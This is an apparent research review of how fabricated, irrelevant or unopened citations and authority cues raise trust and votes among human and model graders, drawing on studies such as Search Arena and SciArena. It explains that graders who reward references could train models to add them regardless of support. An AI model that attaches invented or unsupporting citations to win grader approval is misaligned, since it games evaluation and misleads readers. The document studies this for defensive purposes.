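# Fabricated citations and authoritative references as persuasive cues for human and model graders

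## What a reference tells a grader

A reference names a source that supposedly supports a statement. Readers can check the source, but a reference also influences readers who don't, because a statement with a source looks more credible than one without. The source doesn't have to be real to have this effect. Suppose someone asks for the product of 17 and 24 and gets the answer "418 (Ellery and Thorne, *Multiplication Methods for Schools*, 3rd edition, p. 112)". The product is 408, and the textbook doesn't exist. A grader who does the multiplication will reject the answer despite the reference, but one who skips it sees two surnames, an edition and a page number, and may well prefer this answer to a bare "408".

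Most questions are harder to check than a multiplication problem. People now ask language models (programs, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) about medicine, law and history. Graders, who may be people or other models, then score the answers or choose between them. They often lack the time or knowledge to verify an answer, and then the reference may be the only thing they can judge by.

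### Who grades answers, and what for

Some graders are members of the public. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where a visitor types a question, two anonymous models with web search reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns many such pairwise comparisons into one score per competitor, which gives a ranking. The votes are noisy. When three experts regraded 100 of them, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

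Other graders are experts, and their verdict can decide whether a piece of work is accepted. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) recalls two cases where references counted against the work. A New York attorney was sanctioned in 2023 for a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented, and a paper with authors from Tsinghua University was withdrawn from the machine-learning conference ICLR after reviewers spotted AI-generated references.

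Graders are increasingly language models, called model judges. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLMs-as-Judges* that human grading takes too much time and money to scale. A model judge can score one answer alone, compare two, or rank a list, and the results sometimes conflict. It may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. Without a model answer to compare against, the judge relies on general standards of quality. Its grades are least dependable in fields it knows little about, so a reference can sway it most there.

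*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers use these grades not only to rank models but also to pick documents for a search system and to label data for the next model's post-training. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and tune it on examples, preferences or rewards. Often they first train a reward model to imitate graders' choices and then reward the new model for scoring well with it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the judges' scores directly as the reward, for tasks where answers can't be verified automatically. In such a set-up, a grader that likes references for their own sake would train the new model to add them.

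### How a reference can fail

The simplest failure is the fabricated citation, a reference to a work, case or page that does not exist. People made these before language models did, though mostly through carelessness, according to *GhostCite* (2026). References follow rigid templates, and a language model can fill in a template for any claim. The results are hard to spot by eye because each field can look correct by itself. Among the invented references examined in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), some paired a well-known journal with a title it never published, some combined surnames from the right field into author lists that match no paper, and some had titles that closely paraphrased real ones.

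A dead link is weak evidence that a citation was invented, since web pages disappear. Rao and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for each link that did not open. Across ten models and research agents, 5–18% of cited links did not open, and 3–13% had no archived copy either, so they had probably never existed. With OpenAI's research agent, most of the dead links were real pages that had gone offline. The archive has gaps, so the 3–13% will include a few real pages.

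A reference can also be irrelevant, meaning that the source exists but has nothing to do with the claim. This seems to be much more common than fabrication, at least in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 15 models and 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a provision that does not exist. So about 29 of every 30 bad citations would pass a check that the source exists. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. A model judge classified the citations, and three lawyers who verified citations one by one agreed with its flag for bad ones in 91% of the answers they checked.

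The 45.2% counts irrelevant citations together with ones that contradict the claim. Miroyan and colleagues separate the two by labeling each pair of claim and cited page as support, irrelevant or contradict. The difference matters to a grader who checks, because only a contradicting source is evidence against the answer.

Partial support, where the source covers some of the claim or something close to it, fits none of those three labels well. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests this in law by corrupting correct citations in ways that are increasingly hard to detect. An easy corruption substitutes a different case, while a hard one changes only the page, so that the name, court and topic still fit and only someone who reads the passage against the sentence will notice. Two passages of one judgment can discuss the same doctrine and support different conclusions. *Who Checks the Citations?*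 (2026) also grades legal citation errors by how hard they are to verify, and one type combines the name of one real case with the law-report number of another.

Last, an answer may name an expert or institution without giving a source, as in "cardiologists at a leading university hospital recommend", so the grader has no document to open. Rao and colleagues mention that Perplexity AI, a search assistant, made up reviews and made them sound authoritative by attributing them to named doctors. Naming an expert or institution in this way is an authority cue, meaning anything that lends an answer credibility through a source, expert or institution without adding evidence the grader has seen. A reference the grader hasn't opened is also an authority cue, whether or not it is genuine.

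### When a reference should change a grade

A grader can learn from a reference without opening it if right answers carry references more often than wrong ones do. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the grader cannot tell which. If 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones carry a reference, then 48 of the 56 answers with references are right, or about 86%. The grader should therefore raise the probability that an answer is right from 60% to 86% on seeing a reference, and lower it to 27% on seeing none. If wrong answers carried references as often as right ones, 48 of the 80 answers with references would be right, which is still 60%, and the grader would learn nothing from seeing a reference.

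In general, by Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after seeing a reference = odds before × (share of right answers with references ÷ share of wrong answers with references).

In the favourable case the odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × 4 = 6, which gives the same 86% probability. If wrong answers carried references more often than right ones, a reference should count against an answer. How scholarly the reference looks should matter only to the extent that right answers have better-looking references than wrong ones.

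A person who writes a reference has usually had to find the source, which is presumably easier for a true claim than for a false one. A language model can attach a reference to anything with almost no effort, which pushes the ratio towards 1. A long list of sources doesn't indicate care either. In the same study by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2% were dead. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, but there is no sign that longer lists have a smaller share of dead links.

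Checking references restores the signal, and how much depends on what the grader checks. Suppose, as in the bad case, that right and wrong answers carry references equally often, and that the source supports the claim for 90% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones (some sources are wrong too). Suppose also that invented sources make up the same small share of the failures as in the Colombian study.

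| Situation | Right answers with a reference | Wrong answers with a reference | Chance that such an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| References mostly on right answers, no check | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| References equally common, no check | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Same, keeping only references that exist | 48 | 31 | 61% |
| Same, keeping only references that support the claim | 43 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are made up for illustration, apart from the Colombian one. Checking whether a source exists can be nearly useless, though it would do far better where models mostly invent their sources.

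Testing whether a link works is easy. Rao and colleagues' tool for this is 83 lines of code. It leaves 10–20% of links undecided because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors, although a closer look at 600 of these found that 89% led to working or merely blocked pages. Checking whether a page supports a claim is harder because it requires reading the page. Miroyan and colleagues had a model split each reply into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited, but they did this for about 800 of their 24,069 conversations because of the cost and the difficulty of fetching pages.

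Checking references takes people time and attention. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions with a model's answer to each. When the answer was wrong and came without an explanation, adding links raised the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. Most people opened no links, so an actual check took longer than the extra half-minute. Experts have to make this effort too. The scholars who graded answers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) rarely noticed invented journal names, identifiers or authors, though one caught an error because it was in their own name. They found many more invented details once they had a list of error types to look for.

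### Authority as a mental shortcut

In early research, a speaker's expertise sometimes persuaded people, sometimes had no effect and occasionally backfired. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, proposed that people handle a message in two ways. In systematic processing they think through the arguments, and in heuristic processing they apply a rule of thumb to an easily noticed cue. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness" as examples of such rules. They also say that people want a certain level of confidence before making a judgment and prefer to reach it with as little effort as possible, so they think hard only if the rules of thumb don't make them confident enough. On this account, a respectable-looking reference does harm by making graders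 confident enough to judge a response before they have thought through its arguments.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit most of the persuasion research of their day to this model and a close relative, Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which separates a "central" route through the arguments from a "peripheral" route through cues. A good test of the idea is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), in which 145 undergraduates heard a recording that argued for a compulsory final exam. They were told that the exam might start either the next year or in ten years, when they would be gone, and that the case came from either a commission under a Princeton professor or a high-school class. The recording gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The expert source won significantly more agreement only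 among students whom the exam would not affect, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to those who might have to take it.

Chaiken had compared messages with six arguments and with two, but a listener can count arguments without thinking about any of them, so Petty and colleagues kept the number fixed. A grader can count references in the same way.

A crowd voter or paid annotator with nothing at stake looks much like the student who will have graduated before the policy takes effect, so the theory predicts that references will sway such graders most. This extrapolates from students giving an opinion on a policy to graders who usually have to decide whether an answer is true. The theory also concerns people, and only experiments on model judges can settle whether they have anything like a shortcut.

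Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, defends the shortcut in the W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part five* (2007). He argues that nobody can be an expert in everything that matters to them, so deferring to legitimate experts is sensible. In his example, patients' compliance with their exercises on a physical therapy ward rose 34% after the therapists put their diplomas on the wall (a figure from a magazine interview, with no sample size). The diplomas were real, and the patients were right to take notice. In terms of the calculation above, "experts know best" assumes that the ratio is well above 1, and a fabricated citation exploits people who have correctly learned to assume this. Cialdini's other relevant principle is social proof, the tendency to follow what many others do, especially others like oneself. He illustrates it in the W. P. Carey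 School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007) with hotel guests who reuse towels when a sign tells them most guests do. An answer with a dozen links may persuade through both authority and social proof.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers who add references to answers measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Reported trust is how credible graders say an answer seems, or how confident they say they feel, usually on a scale. A vote is a preference between two answers, and Miroyan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not treat the winner as the correct one. A changed choice occurs when a grader switches answers after the experimenter adds a reference. For model judges, researchers usually report this as a robustness rate, the share of choices that stay the same. They compare it with a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge sees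 an unchanged input again, because a judge may switch even then. Wrong-answer acceptance is the share of incorrect answers that a grader marks as correct. It requires questions with known answers, and it comes closest to measuring harm, because a grader who is swayed by an invented reference has been careless but forms no false belief if the chosen answer is right.

Trust is the easiest measure to misread. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies of people taking advice from AI and distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust a system only because it agrees with them.

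In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the model's answer was wrong and had no explanation, participants who saw three links attached rated its justification higher (3.90 against 2.81 out of 7) and felt more confident in their own final answer (5.43 against 4.92), but they went along with the wrong answer less often (68.2% of the time instead of 78.2%). Someone who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources made people more gullible. The likely reason for the lower agreement is that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so participants could check the answer against them, which invented links would not have allowed. Indeed, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the model when its sources disagreed with it.

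## Readers shown random or incorrect links

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links, but warned that broken or worthless ones might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached links, some of them unrelated to the question, to ChatGPT's answers and asked readers how much they trusted each answer.

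### Relevant links, random links and no links

The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each typed in ten questions of their own choosing, read ChatGPT's answers (cut to three sentences), and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 on a slider. Some people saw no links, while others saw one or five per answer. The researchers, not ChatGPT, supplied the links. They put each finished answer into Google and took the top results as the "relevant" links, so these pages were on the same subject, but nobody established that they supported the answer. The random links came from the search results for earlier participants' questions, so they were irrelevant but not fabricated.

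Answers without links scored 7.73 on average, answers with one link 8.10 and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one link and five could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single link may be enough to reassure a reader. The study design may also matter, because each participant saw only one of the three formats and couldn't compare a long list with a short one, as a grader in a pairwise comparison can.

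The rise of about 0.4 points is modest, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 2. If ratings followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, an answer with links would outscore an equally good one without them about 55% of the time. The researchers added links to right and wrong answers alike, so a link was no reason to trust an answer more, though participants couldn't have known that.

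The comparison between random and relevant links is harder to interpret, because participants mostly couldn't tell which they had. Each link appeared as a bare numeral in square brackets, so random and relevant links looked identical until the participant moved the mouse over the numeral to see the address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (9.8%). *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, an eye-tracking study of chatbot layouts, describes a theory that an element of a page affects credibility only if readers notice it and then interpret it. A numeral is easy to notice, but readers who don't hover over it can conclude only that a source exists.

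Yet in the regression, which adjusts for age, education, politics and other traits, trust was 0.27 points lower for answers with random links than for those with relevant links. If this gap came only from inspected answers, and people hovered equally often in both groups, trust in inspected answers would have to differ by about 2.7 points (0.27 ÷ 0.098). Inspected answers with random links averaged 7.55, so those with relevant links would have to average more than 10, the top of the scale. People who found one bad link might also have trusted later answers less, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and didn't find it.

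Much of the gap may therefore be chance. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, although some people rate everything highly, so its margins of error are too small. If two ratings by the same person correlated at 0.3, for example, the margins would nearly double. The advantage of links over no links would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random links would not.

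Ding and colleagues directly compare random links with no links only for the answers that participants inspected. They report in the published abstract that the rise in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Their regression coefficients (0.39 for having links, −0.27 for random ones) would put trust just 0.13 points higher with random links than with none, a difference that could be chance. But those coefficients don't fit the raw averages well. With 110 people seeing relevant links and 87 seeing random ones, they imply that answers with links scored 0.28 points higher overall, whereas the actual difference was 0.41. Perhaps the researchers also coded people without links as "random" or "valid", as the 3 × 2 grid of conditions suggests. The advantage of random links over none would then be nearer 0.26.

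In this design, readers who don't inspect a link see only a numeral, so a random link must work as well on them as a relevant one. When participants did inspect random links, the score was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for no links, which isn't a significant difference. Inspection seems to have removed the benefit of a random link without making it count much against the answer, although the people who inspected links may have been more doubtful to begin with.

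### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, whom they read as saying that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Applied to chatbots, this predicts that people trust an answer more when they could check it, whether or not they do, and that the people who do check are those who trust it less. Both predictions held. Links raised trust, and participants gave lower ratings to answers whose links they inspected. Men, liberals and city dwellers inspected links more often.

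The study recorded whether the mouse passed over a link's numeral, which is weak evidence that a participant checked the link. Hovering showed the web address, and participants didn't need to open the page. Some hovers must also have been accidental. Of the 101 participants with five links, 59 hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 with one link, but five numerals also give more chances for both accidental and deliberate hovers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish trying to verify an answer from actually finding the error, and a hover is at most an attempt.

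The direction of cause is also unknown. Doubt may lead people to check links, as Baier's idea suggests, or people may check out of curiosity and lose trust because of what they find. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with opened links, and they knew which of the model's answers were right. When the answer was right, participants who opened a source rated the answer's justification 5.04 out of 7, against 5.29 for those who didn't. When it was wrong, the ratings were 4.08 and 4.87. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that some people lowered their ratings because of what they read, though wrong answers may also have aroused more suspicion before people opened the links. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to open links, which would be needed to settle the question.

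Readers may also leave links unchecked because they don't care. Ding's participants earned two dollars for a task that took a median of 17 minutes, and they chose the questions themselves, so they may already have known some answers and not needed others. Trust is only part of the reason someone like this doesn't hover over a link. The same is true of a paid annotator with many answers to grade.

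### How often readers look

People check citations even less in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Google puts an AI-written summary with cited sources, called an AI Overview, above some search results. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary, and ended their browsing session in 26%, compared with 16%.

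The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted a click only if the next page visited was one of the first three cited sources, and they collected the summaries in April for searches made in March, by which time Google may have changed some of them. The study is also observational, so something other than the summaries may have made people click less. Even if the true figure is several times higher, very few readers open a source.

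Readers who are explicitly asked to judge an answer look at its references more often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate, without mentioning references to them. Hovering over references was more common than clicking them, but both stayed below 25% for every system. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had scored poorly.

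| Study | Readers and task | What counted as checking | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults, ordinary searches | Clicking a cited source next | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 paid participants who saw links, rating trust | Hovering over a numeral | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students, judging accuracy | Hovering, clicking | About 22% and 12% with ChatGPT, the most-checked system |
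| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | 308 paid participants, answering hard questions | Opening a link | 25.8% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, earlier study | 16 people thinking aloud | Opening a link | 63.8% |

The highest rate came from people who described their reasoning as they worked, which suggests that being observed encourages checking, but the studies differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison.

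People also differ widely in how often they check sources. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. Those 45 people, about 15% of participants, made up 57% of the cases in which anyone opened a source. A panel of graders is therefore likely to contain a few habitual checkers and many people who judge by appearance, and a majority vote would mostly reflect the judgments of those who don't check. Expertise doesn't guarantee careful checking either, since 76.7% of the 30 peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they don't check references thoroughly.

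### Incorrect links in AI search

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific volunteers may be unusually at ease with technology. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered randomized experiment on a large, representative US sample. On average, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search, but reference links raised their trust in it, even when the links were incorrect or hallucinated. This experiment is a closer match to fabricated citations than Ding's, whose random links led to real pages.

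Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how confident the model was in its text. The highlighting made people less willing to trust or share the information, whether the confidence shown was high or low. It probably reminded them that the model could be wrong, which a link doesn't do. If they had used it to judge how reliable the text was, high confidence should have raised their trust. So a developer who wanted only to maximize trust would add links, including bad ones, and hide the model's uncertainty.

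Trust varied with the topic and with people's education, industry and experience of AI tools, so an average effect will understate how much some readers are swayed. People who trusted AI search more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. The extra clicking is hard to reconcile with the account of trust as the absence of monitoring, which implies that clicking is a sign of doubt. People may click for different reasons. Someone who likes an answer may follow a link to read more about the subject, while someone who hovers over a citation number in a rating task is probably wondering where the answer came from.

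### Stated doubt and political agreement

Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study in which six adults in Seoul answered quiz questions with the help of a chatbot that was right half the time. Half the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure". A "View Source" button led either to a page that supported the answer or to a real but unrelated one. Participants pressed the button 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it didn't. After looking at the source, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching page and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

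That second figure probably reflects too much distrust rather than healthy caution. The researchers had balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions. If about half of the inspected answers with unrelated pages were right, participants rejected at least two thirds of the right ones, treating a bad source as though it contradicted the answer.

The pilot's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Across all trials with unrelated sources, participants adopted 66 of 120 answers, but only about 10 of the 64 whose source they had opened, so they must have adopted practically all of the 56 whose source they hadn't opened. When the source matched, they adopted about 62% of the answers whose source they hadn't opened. These shares should have been similar, because people who hadn't opened the source presumably couldn't tell whether it matched. With six participants, one or two people's habits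 might explain the difference, or the published figures may contain a mistake. The paper also reports that stated doubt lowered adoption more when the source was unrelated than when it matched, but with 60 trials per condition, that is a drop of six answers instead of four.

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), a paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, reports an experiment on whether links increase trust in a chatbot even when its answer goes against the reader's politics. The researchers analyzed ratings from 66 liberal and conservative Americans, who saw screenshots of chatbots instructed to answer as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican. The answers covered topics such as abortion, immigration and gun laws, and had either three links or none. On a 7-point scale, readers trusted the chatbot's competence 0.55 points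 more, and its morality 0.97 points more, when it agreed with their side than when it disagreed. Links made no significant difference to either rating, whether or not the answer agreed with the reader.

This may mean that links don't work on strongly held opinions. Another possible explanation is that links in a screenshot can't be clicked. If links raise trust because readers could use them to check, a picture of a link should have no effect. The study may also have been too small. Ding and colleagues found an effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation, which a study of 66 people could easily miss.

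Participants in Ding and colleagues' study rated answers about 0.3 points higher when the questions were political. Ding and colleagues think this is because people phrase their own political questions in ways that invite agreement. People who grade answers to their own questions, as visitors to ranking sites do, may therefore reward agreement as well as links, and a study that assigns the questions will miss part of that effect.

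### When the answer is known to be wrong

Neither Ding and colleagues nor the political study checked whether the answers were correct, so their ratings can't show whether any trust was misplaced. ChatGPT probably answered most of the questions in Ding's study correctly, since many people will have asked simple ones, and for correct answers a higher trust rating was more accurate. Ding's participants also never had to act on an answer, whereas most research examines reliance but rarely skepticism. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. In one of the reviewed studies, a warning about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

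Kim and colleagues did control whether the answer was wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw links but didn't open them reached the right answer 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no links and 37.0% for participants who opened a link. So unopened links didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers, even though links raised people's confidence. People who leave links unopened may differ from the rest in other ways, and these links appeared as full addresses, including the CIA's World Factbook, which tell a reader more than a numeral does. Even so, the comparison suggests that links affect how people rate an answer more than which answer they choose. This is somewhat reassuring for a person using a chatbot to make a decision, but less so for a developer who collects scores from graders, because the developer relies on the ratings.

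A prominent wrong answer can mislead people even without bad references. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered health questions using ordinary search results, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. Those who saw an incorrect answer in the overview did worse, and they visited few pages. The researchers think this is partly because the snippets on the results page are enough to answer a yes-or-no question, so readers have little reason to open the pages themselves.

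Links can also be designed to expose errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tests citations that link a chatbot's statement about a dataset to the analysis behind it and highlight any inconsistency between the two. When statements were correct, adding citations or program code as explanations tended to raise perceived accuracy. When statements were incorrect, citations lowered perceived accuracy compared with both code and no explanation, since readers could see the mismatch without looking for it. The citations also tended to make people think the whole system was less reliable, although explanations had improved that impression in the team's earlier experiment. The researchers attribute this to errors becoming easier to notice. If so, a chatbot would get a lower trust rating for showing its mistakes, while random links behind a numeral reduced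 trust little or not at all in Ding's experiment.

A false claim may also keep misleading people after they have read it. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, 295 people chose a medication after reading standard information about the options and a chatbot's reply with false claims of varying severity. More severe falsehoods changed how people understood one of the risks and made them more likely to confuse the source of a claim, especially when the chatbot had invented a causal mechanism. Someone who misremembers an invented mechanism as part of the standard information has no reason to check the chatbot's sources.

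## Votes for answers whose citations do not support them

Trust ratings like those in Ding's study each concern a single answer. Ranking sites instead ask people to choose between two answers, and the votes don't include reasons, so a vote alone can't show whether citations affected it. Researchers have therefore collected many votes, checked the citations in the answers, and compared the results with the votes.

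### An early audit of AI search

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four of the first search engines that wrote answers and cited web pages for them. They tested each engine with 1,450 questions, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four workers hired on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated how useful each answer seemed on a 5-point scale before judging whether the cited pages supported it.

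On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The system with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful:

| System | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
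| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96, but it comes from only four averages, which differ by at most 0.28 points. Without Bing Chat, it would be about −0.78 across the remaining three.

Liu and colleagues think copying explains why systems with more accurate citations tended to be rated less helpful. Bing Chat's sentences followed the cited pages most closely, which made its citations accurate but its answers worse. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The workers were right to find this unhelpful, so the correlation doesn't mean that they liked bad citations. In *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Liu advises readers to be most suspicious of the statements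 that look most convincing. The correlation is across systems, so it supports this advice for choosing between them but not for judging statements from the same one.

YouChat's rating doesn't fit well with the idea that people reward answers simply for having citations. So few of its sentences were supported that most must have had no citations, yet the workers rated it highest. However, they saw one answer at a time, and the systems differed in many ways besides citations.

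### How Search Arena labeled citations

Search Arena collects visitors' votes between pairs of answers. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting, and can also choose a tie or "both are bad". The 12 search models in the main data came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Replies had clickable citations and an expandable list of references. Each company has its own citation format, which might reveal the model, so the site sometimes substituted a standard format. The substitution made little difference to the votes.

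Miroyan and colleagues tested whether voters care if a citation supports the claim it is attached to. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, such as factual lookup, recommendation and creative writing. They downloaded more than 20,000 cited documents for 780 conversations and left out samples with pages they couldn't fetch. A Gemini model then labeled whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the model.

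Liu's workers could record partial support, but in Miroyan and colleagues' data a page that covers half a claim must count as either supporting or irrelevant. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected pairs labeled irrelevant, they found sources only loosely related to the claim, connections that the model had made up, and inferences that went slightly beyond the page. A voter who skimmed such a page might well have been satisfied. The result for irrelevant citations therefore applies mostly to pages that come close to supporting the claim, and less to links as unrelated as the random ones in Ding's experiment.

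### What the coefficients mean

The researchers related these labels to the votes with a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind Chatbot Arena, the site to which Search Arena belongs. The Bradley–Terry model behind the site's ranking predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' scores, or strengths. LMSYS adds a term for some feature of the replies, such as their length:

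log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + coefficient × A's lead in the feature

Reply A's lead is its count minus reply B's, divided by the sum of the two. If A has six supporting citations and B has four, A's lead is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. LMSYS then "normalizes" the leads, presumably by dividing them by their standard deviation so that different features can be compared. One unit would then be a fairly typical lead.

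A coefficient of zero would mean the feature makes no difference after accounting for which two models wrote the replies. A coefficient of 0.27 multiplies a reply's odds of winning by e^0.27, or about 1.31, for each unit by which it leads on the feature. If the two models are equally strong, a reply with a one-unit lead would win about 57% of the time instead of 50%.

Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a typical lead in either gave an answer about the same advantage. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Across the full set of votes, the coefficient for the number of cited sources was 0.209, which means an answer with a one-unit lead wins about 55% of the time. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which means about 58%. These advantages are modest in any one vote, but a ranking combines thousands of votes,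 and the site that Miroyan and colleagues launched had collected 109,629 by December 2025.

The authors conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. I would put less weight on how close the two numbers are.

With about 780 conversations, each coefficient would have a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the true values could easily differ by 0.2 in either direction. Labeling errors also make the two coefficients more similar. If Gemini had assigned "support" and "irrelevant" at random, the coefficients would have come out about equal whatever the voters thought.

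The similar coefficients for irrelevant and supporting citations don't mean that one of each is worth the same, because the formula measures relative leads. One irrelevant citation against none gives the largest possible lead, 1, while six supporting citations against four give only 0.2. The evidence is firmer that voters didn't penalize irrelevant citations, since their coefficient of 0.27 is nearly four standard errors above zero. The regression found no effect for contradicting citations, but it could have missed a real penalty, because models write from the pages they cite and such citations are probably rare.

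Votes did vary with the type of source cited. Replies citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow did slightly better (0.073), as did those citing community sites (0.061) and social media (0.057), while replies citing Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing replies and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news. If so, voters may have reacted to the content of the reply without looking at the source.

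### Researchers voting on scientific answers

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar site for questions about scientific literature, with 20,832 votes. For its first phase they recruited 102 researchers, mostly PhD students, in fields from crop science to history. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour of training. A second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the comparisons and agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. Researchers who judged their own comparisons again after two weeks or more gave the same judgment 94% of the time. Voters and experts on Search Arena agreed 68% of the time.

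SciArena does the search itself and gives both models the same 30 relevant passages from papers. Each model decides what to cite. The site also removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points, which can sway voters.

For the citation analysis, Zhao and colleagues sampled 3,000 votes. OpenAI's o4-mini compared each cited passage with what the answer said about that paper and assigned one of the same three labels. The researchers then merged "irrelevant" with "contradicting" and ran the same kind of regression.

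| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Members of the public | Researchers |
| Sources | Each model searches the web | Both models get the same 30 passages |
| Sample with labeled citations | About 780 conversations | 3,000 votes |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, merged with contradicting |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Merged with irrelevant |
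| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, a typical lead in supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, and a typical lead in bad ones lowered it to about 46%. These effects nearly cancel out, which may be why the total number of citations hardly mattered. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a later reanalysis of SciArena votes, found that people preferred answers with fewer citations, as long as the citations were diverse.

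### Why the two groups of voters differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference in votes between the sites, but it can't be separated from their other differences because no one had the public and the researchers vote on the same answers. A researcher may recognize a cited paper, or know that it couldn't have shown what the answer attributes to it, without opening it. This seems likelier than careful checking, which most of the peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* skip.

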